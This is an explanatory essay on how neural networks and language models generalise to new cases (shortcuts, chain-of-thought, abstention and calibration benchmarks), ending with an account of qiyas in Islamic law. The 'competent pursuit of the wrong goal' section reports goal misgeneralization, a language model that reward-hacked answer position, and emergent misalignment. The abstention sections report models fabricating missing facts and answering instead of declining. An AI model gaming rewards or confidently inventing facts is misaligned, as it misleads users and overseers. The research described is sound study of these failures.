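Designers can avoid this problem by building the right non-linear step into the network, but they have to know which step the task needs. Xu and colleagues did this for tasks such as finding shortest paths, and their networks then worked on larger graphs than those in training. All of these experiments used small networks with numerical inputs. A language model reads word pieces from a fixed list, which cannot grow without limit as a number can, so the result does not apply to it directly.

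### Reversion to a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different pattern for inputs with many dimensions, such as photographs. As the images became less like those in training, the network's outputs moved towards one fixed answer. This answer was often close to the "optimal constant solution", the best fixed output for a model that ignores its input. For a classifier trained on ten equally common kinds of object, that is a probability of 10% for each kind. For the licensing office, which required a licence in half of its 1,000 past decisions, it is a 50% probability that a licence is required.

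The researchers measured how unfamiliar a set of inputs was by training a second, small model to distinguish those inputs from the training data. Across eight datasets, mostly of images but including product reviews, the main network's outputs were closer to the constant when the second model could distinguish the inputs more easily. This pattern did not hold for adversarial images, which people alter on purpose to fool a network.

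Each layer of a network multiplies the previous layer's signal by its weights and adds its biases. Training tunes the weights to patterns that recur in the training data. An unfamiliar image matches those patterns less well, so the signal is smaller and shrinks further with each layer. Near the output, little remains except the biases, which are the same for every input. Kang and colleagues calculated what their networks would output if the signal in a late layer were zero, and the result was close to the optimal constant. For a simplified network, they proved that the final bias depends on the balance of labels among the training examples nearest the decision boundary. If those examples are typical, the bias matches the balance of labels in the whole dataset.

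This is compatible with the straight lines, because Xu and colleagues followed inputs outwards from the origin, where the signal grows with distance. A noisy photograph has pixel values in much the same range as a clear one, and only the pattern is unfamiliar.

Whether the constant is a safe answer depends on what the network predicts. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and declining to answer scores 0. For a network that predicts the score of each option, the constant is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 for each of ten categories and 0 for declining. In the experiments, such networks declined more often as the images got stranger. Ordinary classifiers, which learn only which category is correct, almost never declined. The evidence comes from image classifiers and DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, not from the large models that people now use as chatbots.

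### Shortcuts

A newly arising case may look familiar. The fast electric bicycle has a familiar engine and speed, so a model can apply whatever rule worked in training. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on held-out data from the training distribution but fails under other conditions, where the intended rule would still work.

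Researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than guessing. It had learned location instead of shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked in training, because the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training data favoured shape, the rule people expect, over the other two. The network's design also affects which rule it can learn. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the picture, could not have used location.

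Geirhos and colleagues also describe a program that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, and to combine this with how common pneumonia was there. Such a rule can score well without using any information about the lungs. Suppose 80% of scans from one hospital and 10% from another show pneumonia. If the hospitals send equal numbers of scans, a program that answers "pneumonia" for every scan from the first and "healthy" for every scan from the second is right 85% of the time.

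Geirhos and colleagues argue that even very large datasets contain shortcuts, because many shortcuts reflect real regularities. For example, cows mostly stand on grass, and image classifiers have failed to recognise a cow on a beach. Their examples date from 2020 or earlier and come mostly from image recognition.

### Falling back on the usual version of a task

Many tasks have a usual version that dominates the training data. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on versions where the procedure stayed the same but one convention changed. In base-9 addition, for example, 27 + 35 = 63, because 7 + 5 makes one nine and three left over. In ordinary arithmetic, the answer is 62. The table shows the percentage of two-digit sums that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, got right.

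| Base | Answer only | Step by step | Step by step, after 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 |

Misunderstanding the instruction explains little of the gap, since GPT-4 could name the next number in base 9 in 90% of cases. Difficulty does not explain the ranking well either. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are the closest to ordinary arithmetic. Bases 8 and 16 are more common in text because programmers use them.

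The other ten tasks gave similar results. In a version of the programming language Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0, GPT-4's accuracy at working out what a program does fell from 73.5% to 24.8%. When Wu and colleagues swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops in chess, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether an opening was legal fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

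Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the altered tasks may be inherently harder. Base 11, for instance, needs an extra digit. The models also beat chance on most of the altered tasks, and those that were better at the usual version tended to be better at the altered one, so some of their skill carried over. Wu and colleagues therefore treat reasoning and reciting as two ends of a scale. A similar bias towards the usual answer could matter when a user supplies an amended law and the old version appears often in the training data.

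These numbers come from models of early 2023. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six much stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, by asking them to work out the long-run consequences of a changed premise. All six remained far from perfect, and all did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where the mechanisms are more stable. These results do not show that such models still revert to base 10, because the questions have no single correct answer like 63 and require a long causal argument as well as setting aside the usual premise. Both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 have also since had successors.

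### New combinations of familiar steps

Language models now usually write out intermediate steps before a final answer, which is called chain of thought. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked whether these steps are reasoning or an imitation of steps in the training data. They trained models from scratch on letter puzzles so that they could control what the models had seen. The puzzles are built from two operations. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. Each puzzle applies two operations in a row.

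The models solved every puzzle that used a pair of operations from training. When they were trained on three of the four possible pairs and tested on the fourth, which moves the first letter to the end twice, they got only 0.01% of the puzzles completely right. Their written steps were always correct, but their final answers were almost always wrong, apparently because they finished the puzzle as they would have finished the most similar pair from training. Models trained only on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to reach the usual length. Fine-tuning (a further round of training) quickly repaired the failure on new pairs, even when the new pairs made up only about 0.015% of the data.

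The paper adds a theorem, similar to the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, that sets an upper limit on test error. This limit rises with the distance between the training and test distributions, so the theorem allows failure on new cases but does not predict it. When the two distributions do not overlap, the limit is at least twice the largest possible loss and therefore does not constrain the error.

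Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, replies that a model of about 600,000 parameters is too small to support conclusions about reasoning models. He adds that shifting letters is computation rather than reasoning, because it never requires choosing between approaches or abandoning a wrong one, and that people also do badly outside their own fields. The revised paper partly answers the objection about size. It reports similar trends in models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and in two existing models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, fine-tuned on the puzzles.

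The narrowness of the training data seems a more serious problem. A model trained on three of the four pairs is in the same position as the licensing office after one province had exempted slow petrol mopeds. The data contain each part of the new case but fit more than one rule for combining them. A person would assume that an operation does the same thing wherever it occurs, but these puzzles alone give a model little basis for generalizing that way.

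Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, got a very different result with more varied puzzles. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, on chains of three operations drawn from a set of five, such as reversing or duplicating a sequence of symbols. On chains of nine operations, it scored 79% when it wrote out the steps and 5% when it did not. In another experiment, one of the operations appeared in training only by itself, never in a chain. The model still solved between 67% and 87% of nine-step chains, depending on which operation was held out of the training chains.

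Liang and colleagues explain this by the reuse of single steps. A nine-step chain is new, but each step in it resembles a step from training, so the error on the whole chain is at most a constant times the sum of the errors on the steps. That requires the model to write down everything the next step needs. When the researchers left out the list of remaining operations and the current sequence at each step, average accuracy on seven-step chains fell from 85% to 68%. Length also reduced accuracy by more than the accumulation of single-step errors would explain. The model solved 99.3% of three-step chains, and at that rate three of them in a row would succeed about 98% of the time, but it solved only 79% of nine-step chains.

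Most studies of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones, find that training on problems with few parts helps models solve problems with more parts. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on two-part problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69%. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), models trained on chains of at most four steps succeeded on chains of up to 11. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used the game Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The trained models handled more numbers than in training and expressions with new structures, but they remained weak on expressions nested to the right, such as a − (b − (c − d)).

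It is less clear whether a model can learn to combine skills it has only practised separately. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning helped models trained on two-part problems solve problems with three to five parts, but it had no effect if the earlier training contained no combined problems. The paper notes that another study found the opposite. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also concludes that practising single skills may not be enough, and that practising combined tasks improves the single skills too.

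A case may also require a method that is not in the training problems. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on families of mathematics problems and found that they improved greatly on familiar types, but their accuracy was near zero in most settings that needed a new strategy. This result covers one training method in mid-2025 and may not apply to later and larger systems.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

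The failures described so far are wrong answers, but a system that acts can also fail by competently pursuing the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. One used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

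The reward was correct throughout, but "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues name two conditions for this kind of failure. Training must be varied enough to teach skills that still work in a new setting, and some other goal must be correlated with the intended one during training but not afterward. They consider the result potentially worse than plain incompetence, because a capable agent can use its skills to cause very bad outcomes.

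Scores alone can hide the problem by looking like partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), a repeat of the experiment, the agent got the coin in 59% of levels. A baseline agent, included to estimate how often an agent picks up the coin in passing, got it in 55.5%, and the difference may come only from better dodging.

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to find lines or yellow things, and the training levels fit both goals.

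Adding a little variety to training helps considerably. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the CoinRun agent much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. Both remedies depend on the designer thinking to vary the coin's position. Later work such as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) still uses small mazes, so the clearest demonstrations come from game-playing agents far simpler than current language models.

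Some evidence also comes from language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. The model learned to pursue the answer's position, which could equally be called a shortcut, and its behaviour also shifted on kinds of data outside its training. The researchers built the bias in deliberately, so the experiment shows that a language model can acquire such a goal, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

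*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares emergent misalignment with goal misgeneralisation. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of examples, such as harmful advice in one field, makes it behave badly across many unrelated subjects. In both cases, a model generalises from narrow training in an unintended way. But giving harmful advice is already bad behaviour, whereas the CoinRun agent's training rewarded exactly what its designers wanted.

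## Recognising a new case and declining to answer

A model that would get a question about a fast electric bicycle wrong does less harm if it says it is unsure or declines to answer. To decline at the right moments, a model has to detect that an input is unusual, estimate how likely its answer is to be right, and abstain when that likelihood is too low. A model can have some of these abilities without the others. A vision model might detect stickers all over a photograph and still be right to answer "dog". A language model might write in its reasoning that a question lacks a necessary fact, and then answer it anyway.

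### Detecting unusual inputs

A typical detector scores how closely each input resembles the training data and flags the input if the score falls below a threshold. Developers can set the threshold using familiar inputs, for example so that the detector wrongly flags only 5% of them. They can't measure how many unfamiliar inputs it will miss, because they don't have those inputs yet.

Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied when an algorithm trained only on known categories can learn to detect inputs from unknown ones. They used the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning, in which a task is learnable if, given enough examples, an algorithm will very probably come close to the best possible performance, whichever of the permitted distributions it faces. They found a condition that must hold for detection to be learnable, and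 used it to prove that detection is impossible to learn in several scenarios. They also noted that some assumptions behind these theorems may not hold in practice.

Detection can fail when new inputs look the same as old ones. If the licensing office's forms record only speed, a hydrogen-powered machine that does 20 km/h has the same entry as an exempt electric one at the same speed. No detector that uses only the forms can tell them apart.

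Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They observe that detection works reasonably well in practice, although the theory is highly pessimistic. Part of the pessimism comes from requiring uniform learnability, where one number of training examples must be enough for every problem of a given kind. If the number can depend on the problem, several of the negative results become positive, but a developer may not know in advance how many examples are enough.

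Even a perfect detector of unusual inputs would miss some newly arising cases. After Utah lowered its blood-alcohol limit, drivers could ask about the limit in the same words as before, so nothing in the question was unusual. The detector would also flag inputs that the model handles well, such as the artificial distortions on which the best vision models did as well as people. A flag is a reason to doubt the answer, but it doesn't measure how likely the answer is to be wrong.

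### Calibration on familiar and new cases

That likelihood is the subject of calibration. A model is calibrated if, for every level of confidence c,

P(answer is right | confidence is c) = c

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the first stage of a language model's training tends to produce a rough form of calibration. In this stage, the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to text that occurs. If the model's probabilities for a large group of answers were all too high or all too low, rescaling them would reduce the loss, so training that has reached a minimum will have removed such errors. The paper reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after this stage and less so after reinforcement learning.

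But calibration is an average over a particular distribution, and a model can lose it when the distribution changes. For example, the influenza model trained on a clinic's July records is calibrated in July but not in January, when the same symptoms are much more likely to mean influenza.

Good calibration overall can also hide poor calibration on new cases. Suppose a model is 90% confident in every answer, but gets 91% of familiar cases right and only 40% of new ones. If new cases make up 2% of its questions, its overall accuracy is 0.98 × 91% + 0.02 × 40%, or about 90%, so it would appear almost perfectly calibrated in a test on the whole mixture. Testing the new cases separately would reveal the problem, but only after somebody had worked out the correct answers.

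Models can be expected to get some facts wrong even without a shift. Kalai and colleagues consider arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. They prove that after the first stage of training, a calibrated model's rate of false answers about such facts will be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. The proof builds on Alan Turing's method of estimating the total probability of everything not yet seen from the share of observations seen exactly once.

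### Why tests reward guessing

Later stages of training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" instead. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. The expected score of a guess is therefore its probability of being right, which is never below the zero for abstaining. Even a blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore one with the same knowledge that abstains when unsure. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains fabrications.

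They propose a rule with a stated confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −t/(1−t). The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is above t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 90% sure, and right 90% of the time, can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points per question. If it is just as sure on new cases but gets only 40% of them right, it scores 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4. Under ordinary grading the same model would earn 0.4 and beat one that abstained.

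This rule penalises overconfidence, but it doesn't identify which answers the model should withhold. A model that estimates a 90% chance of being right should answer based on that estimate, and any mistake shows up only in the score. Developers could train on such scores, but only on cases where someone already knows the answer.

Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state the threshold, t, so that a model can adjust to it. A tester can then vary t and see whether the model answers less often, and makes fewer errors, as the penalty rises. The researchers also want the best-known benchmarks to adopt the rule, because a few specialised tests of honesty would have little effect while many others reward guessing. The ideal penalty would reflect the harm a mistake does, but they consider this impractical because the harm differs between uses and users. Even if the model is connected to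 a search engine, ordinary grading still favours a guess when the search finds nothing, as it would for a case that nobody has decided.

### How often models abstain

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest measurement, covering 20 models and 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question is how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, with the dog's weight left out. Others have no known answer, rest on a false premise, or concern facts that changed after the model's training cutoff. The researchers counted an answer as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, pointed out the problem or gave only a partial reply. Another language model classified the answers, and its labels matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

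Models' success at declining to answer ranged from almost perfect on one set of famously unknown facts to almost zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Model size made hardly any difference, even between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. On questions whose answers had changed since the training cutoff, models that were more accurate on the answerable questions tended to abstain less on the unanswerable ones. Models with higher accuracy scores may therefore be less reliable about recent changes.

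Additional training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average in the two models for which Kirichenko and colleagues could make a direct comparison. These models often invented the missing fact and solved the resulting problem. They expressed more uncertainty in their written reasoning than in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable, but fail to abstain when it is not. In such cases the model detects the problem and has a usable estimate, but fails to act on that estimate when it answers. A system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) that described when to abstain increased abstention without causing many more refusals of answerable questions.

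Two papers from 2026 also found that reasoning affects abstention. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models from six families with versions trained only to follow instructions. The reasoning versions had a larger gap between their success at answering and at abstaining. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave models 6,069 pairs of an image and an instruction for a robot. The models rarely abstained, and when they did, the object in the instruction was usually plainly absent. They seldom abstained when the instruction could have meant either of two objects. Within the GPT 5.4 family, size again mattered little, and more reasoning effort led to less abstention.

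Tests on religious questions show that abstention can depend strongly on incidental features of the question. *Sacred or Synthetic?* introduced FiqhQA, a set of 960 questions covering 120 rulings on matters such as prayer and fasting, each asked for four Sunni schools in both English and Arabic. When the models were not invited to abstain, GPT-4o was the most accurate of the six tested, with 46% of its English answers and 28% of its Arabic answers fully correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 41% and 26%. The researchers then gave 96 of the questions to the three best models, with an instruction to say "I don't know" at the slightest doubt and a threat of jail if they didn't.

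In English, GPT-4o never abstained, and about 45% of its answers were wrong. Gemini abstained on 20% of the English questions but 90% of the Arabic ones, where only about 1% of its responses were wrong and 9% were right. Its accuracy had differed far less between the two languages, so its abstention rate did not simply follow its accuracy. A harsher warning made GPT-4o abstain on 38% of the Arabic questions, with 30% still wrong. The samples are small, and the models are now old. All the questions have settled answers in an encyclopedia, so abstaining on them shows caution about a gap in the model's knowledge, not recognition of a nazila.

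### False premises and arguments with no basis

A question can also rest on a false premise, which a model must notice before it can decline to accept it. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), a test of Islamic legal knowledge and reasoning, includes 51 such questions. One is what happens if only three of the four male witnesses supposedly needed for a marriage contract are present. Another is how a famous Hanafi book exemplifies Maliki methods.

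Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro challenged 92% of the false premises when the prompt included worked examples. GPT-5 accepted 18%, and GPT-OSS-120B, the worst of the nine models, accepted 86%. Five models accepted more than 40% according to the paper's detailed results, although its abstract gives the number as six. The worked examples did not reduce acceptance, which averaged 41% with them and 37% without. Across the whole benchmark, even the leading models abstained on fewer than 4% of questions, although they got about a third of all questions wrong or only partly right.

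Of the 51 false premises, 45 concern a book's author, school or period. A model that has learned the correct fact can use it to reject the premise, which may be why the models with better overall scores accepted fewer of them. False premises about newly arising cases are probably harder to reject. If someone asks what a medieval jurist ruled about milk banks, the model has to recognise that no such ruling exists. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) raises a similar concern about people who represent themselves in court and describe their claims through popular misconceptions of the law. It predicts that the model will most likely build on the user's mistake, but does not measure this.

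Older models declined few legal questions. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 whether particular American court cases were real, and recorded an abstention rate of zero for all four. The exception was a task about quotations, where many of the models abstained when the prompt contained no worked examples.

*Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, a paper by Zhang, Gray and colleagues for a June 2025 workshop, reports a more controlled experiment in which models were explicitly told to produce no argument when the disputes had nothing in common. The paper describes invented trade-secret disputes by lists of standard facts, which lawyers and computer scientists in this field call factors. In each test, a model received a current dispute and two precedents. It had to argue for the plaintiff from one precedent, answer for the defendant with the other, and then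 reply for the plaintiff. In 30 of the 90 tests, the current dispute shared no factor with either precedent. For instance, the current plaintiff had taken security measures and the defendant had used invasive techniques, while the precedents concerned disclosures in public and information available elsewhere.

Most of the eight models argued anyway. On the other 60 tests, they had been over 90% accurate in not attributing factors to cases that lacked them, so they could evidently read the lists. Spotting the lack of overlap only requires comparing short lists, so this looks like another failure to act. But the test uses a narrow idea of what can be argued, since a lawyer with no similar precedent could still argue from a statute or from the purpose of trade-secret law.

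### The cost of abstaining too often

A model that never makes a false statement is easy to build. Kalai and colleagues describe one that answers a fixed list of questions from stored answers, uses a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This model would be safe but useless on newly arising cases, because it would decline to answer all of them.

In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of mistake in eight recent models. They had language models write 194 multiple-choice questions from research papers on the Arctic, each with an option to abstain. They asked each question in two versions, one that included the right answer and one that replaced it with a wrong answer. The table covers the version with the right answer. Its figures are approximate, calculated from the published rates. The last column applies the rule of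 Kalai and colleagues, which the benchmark does not use.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Points per question at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 58% | 42% | 0% | −0.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 38% | 6% | −0.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | 20% | 36% | −0.1 |
| ChatGPT Astra | 34% | 3% | 63% | 0.2 |
| A model that always abstains | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.0 |

Among the four named models, Sol ranks first and Astra last under ordinary grading. Adding the penalty reverses the order and places the model that always abstains above three of the four. All eight models used high reasoning effort, so models that reason extensively are not always reluctant to abstain, at least when abstaining is a listed option.

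Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically clear for just two models, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. This isn't necessarily a flaw in the other models, because a model that hasn't learned an obscure finding can't detect whether the right answer is missing, so it has the same reason to abstain in both versions. But Sol almost never abstained in either version. The questions also have a weakness, because other language models wrote and checked them and no expert reviewed them.

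The scoring rule does not penalise abstentions, but a person with a decision to make may lose something by getting no answer. If that loss equals c points, answering is the better choice whenever p is above t − c(1 − t). With t = 0.75 and a loss of one point, the threshold drops from 75% to 50%. A patient who can see a doctor tomorrow and one who can't see a doctor at all may reasonably want different thresholds from the same model.

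A model can also explain what is known about a new case without ruling on it. If asked about the fast electric bicycle, it could say that the office has never decided such a case, and that the outcome depends on whether licences exist for safety or for clean air. Kirichenko and colleagues would count that as an abstention, though it gives the user most of what anyone could know. *Sacred or Synthetic?* makes a similar point about financial and social dealings in Islamic law. It considers abstaining insufficient there, and expects a competent system to identify what is missing from the question and ask for it.

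## How jurists extend rules to new cases

The licensing office's past decisions don't give the reason for requiring licences. Jurists often have to work out such reasons and defend them against colleagues who propose others. Sunni jurists developed an explicit method for this, called qiyas. Hallaq (1997) reports in *A History of Islamic Legal Theories* that analogy, the main form of qiyas, takes up a third or more of a typical treatise on legal theory. Judges in common-law countries such as England and the United States do similar work with past judgments, but legal philosophers still dispute exactly what these judges are doing.

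### The four parts of qiyas

Qiyas extends a ruling from a known case to a new one because the reason for the ruling applies to both. Its four parts are the known case (asl), the new case (far'), the ruling (hukm) and the reason ('illa). The known case must come from the Quran, the Sunna (the Prophet's words and conduct, as recorded in reports called hadiths) or a consensus of jurists, and none of these may already cover the new case. In the standard example, the Quran forbids grape wine because it intoxicates. Date wine also intoxicates, so the ban extends to it. Kamali and al-Haj, in *Abbreviation of Principles of Islamic Jurisprudence*, extend the same ban to narcotics.

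| Known case | Ruling | 'Illa | New case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking grape wine | forbidden | it intoxicates | taking narcotic drugs |
| Selling goods after the call to Friday prayer | forbidden | it diverts people from prayer | other kinds of transaction |
| Judging a dispute while angry | forbidden | the effect of anger on the judge | judging while extremely hungry |

The wine example is simplified. One hadith calls every intoxicant *khamr*, the Quran's word for wine, and a jurist who relies on it needs no analogy to forbid date wine. Abu Hanifa, the founder of the Hanafi school, took *khamr* to mean only grape wine and allowed some other drinks in amounts that did not intoxicate.

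Finding and applying an 'illa is a form of ijtihad. Jurists trace its authority to a report about Mu'adh ibn Jabal, whom the Prophet sent to govern Yemen. The Prophet asked how he would decide a case if he found no revealed text on it. Mu'adh answered that he would use his own reasoning, and the Prophet approved. The conclusion is usually only probable, unless the text clearly states the 'illa. A mufti's opinion (fatwa) also does not bind the person who asked. Much therefore depends on who gives the opinion. *Constructing Legal Reasoning* (Sofuoğlu and Iskandar, 2025) notes that al-Samarqandi's tenth-century *Kitab al-Nawazil* already contained a chapter on the qualities a mufti must have and the procedure to follow.

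### Finding the 'illa

Sometimes the text gives the 'illa, the reason for the ruling. When someone asked the Prophet about bartering ripe dates for unripe ones, he asked whether unripe dates lose weight as they dry. Told that they do, he ruled the barter illicit. Other texts only imply the reason. When a man had intercourse with his wife during the fasting hours of Ramadan, the Prophet told him to free a slave as penance. The 'illa might be intercourse in particular or breaking the fast in general. Hanafis and Malikis take the broader view, so they require the same penance from someone who deliberately eats during the fasting hours. Shafi'is and Hanbalis limit it to intercourse.

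When the text does not settle the reason for a rule (its 'illa), jurists can list the candidates and eliminate those that fail. A well-known hadith forbids exchanging gold, silver, wheat, barley, dates or salt for a different amount of the same good. Kamali and al-Haj test four possible reasons. They rule out sustaining life because salt does not do so, edibility because gold and silver are not edible, and growing in the soil because neither salt nor metal does. Only the fourth fits all six goods, which is that people sell them by measure, meaning weight or volume. Shafi'i jurists nevertheless settled on edibility for the four foodstuffs and explained gold and silver separately by their use as money. They also argued by elimination, saying that the ban covers bread, which people do not sell by weight or volume, so only edibility is left. That argument can persuade only someone who already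 accepts that the ban covers bread.

Both accounts fit all six goods, but they disagree about others:

| Exchange | If the 'illa is weight or measure | If the 'illa is edibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kg of wheat for 2 kg of wheat | forbidden | forbidden |
| 1 kg of iron for 2 kg of iron | forbidden | allowed |
| Two eggs for three eggs | allowed | forbidden |

According to Hallaq, the Shafi'is thought that God had attached the ban to edibility, but they did not claim to know his purpose in doing so.

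Jurists also check whether the ruling applies when the proposed 'illa is present and lapses when it is absent. Grape juice is lawful, becomes unlawful when it ferments into wine, and is lawful again once the wine has turned to vinegar. Intoxication appears and disappears at the same points. One medieval theorist compared this test to watching two men who are always together on Tuesday mornings, when there is a lecture on legal theory, and never on other days. The lecture probably brings them together, unless something else happens at the same hour. The wine example has the same difficulty, because wine's distinctive smell also appears with fermentation and disappears when the wine turns to vinegar, and nobody thinks the smell is the reason for the ban.

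To exclude the smell, a jurist needs the test of suitability (munasaba). A property is suitable if a ban based on it would achieve one of the law's aims. Al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, argued that even if the Quran had given no reason for banning wine, people could see that drunkenness does harm and that a ban prevents it. He ranked the protection of life, mind, property and offspring among the law's highest aims. However, a jurist may not alter a text even for a sensible purpose. A ruler who had broken the Ramadan fast by intercourse asked Yahya, a judge in al-Andalus, what penance he owed. Yahya told him to fast for sixty days, apparently because freeing a slave was too easy for a ruler. Kamali and al-Haj call this answer incorrect because the hadith allows a person to free a slave instead.

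At the licensing office, "petrol" and "fast" each fit all 1,000 decisions, so neither elimination nor checking presence and absence can separate them. Only suitability can, and judging it requires a view about what licences are for.

A rule's purpose (hikma) differs from its 'illa, the feature that triggers the rule. For example, a traveller may break the Ramadan fast. The purpose is to relieve hardship, but hardship varies from person to person and is hard to verify, so Hanafis and Shafi'is treat travel as the 'illa. A traveller in comfort may therefore eat, while a labourer who suffers at home cannot claim the traveller's concession by analogy. Malikis and Hanbalis are more willing to reason directly from the purpose, which gives them flexibility but requires them to judge in each case how much hardship is enough.

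### Attacking an 'illa

A jurist who proposed an 'illa had to defend it, and many works on legal theory included chapters on how to do so in debate. An opponent could end the matter by producing a text that already covered the new case. Otherwise, the opponent might argue that the known case was an exception. For example, the Prophet once accepted the testimony of one man, Khuzayma, as equal to that of two witnesses, and jurists do not extend this privilege to other honest men.

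Opponents also used counterexamples against a proposed 'illa. Shafi'is rejected weight as the 'illa of the rule on unequal exchange because people could lawfully exchange unequal amounts of some goods sold by weight. Some theorists thought one such case refuted an 'illa, while others let its defender add a qualification. An opponent could also accept the 'illa but deny that the new case has it, for instance by arguing that a drink that causes only a lapse of memory does not intoxicate.

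Two proposed reasons for a rule (each called an 'illa) may pass all of these tests. Hallaq lists eleven considerations for choosing between them. An 'illa stated in a text is better than an inferred one, and an 'illa that has solved many cases is better than one that has solved few. Some jurists also preferred the 'illa that leads to a prohibition, because it is safer. In their example, a man who suspects that one of a group of women is his long-lost sister, but could not recognise her, should marry none of them.

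Most jurists also refused to build one analogy on another. If someone extends the rule on wheat to sugar because both are edible, and then from sugar to lead because people sell both by weight, lead and wheat need not share the original reason. Al-Ghazali compared this to looking for matching pebbles on a beach and throwing away each pebble once a similar one turns up, so that the tenth may look nothing like the first.

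### Where analogy stops

Jurists can extend a rule by analogy only if they understand the reason for it, and many ritual rules have no reason that people can understand. Nobody can say why a prayer has its particular number of prostrations, for example, so jurists can't extend that number to something else. Exceptions are also a poor basis for analogy. The Prophet counted Khuzayma's testimony as equal to that of two witnesses, but jurists don't extend this to other people.

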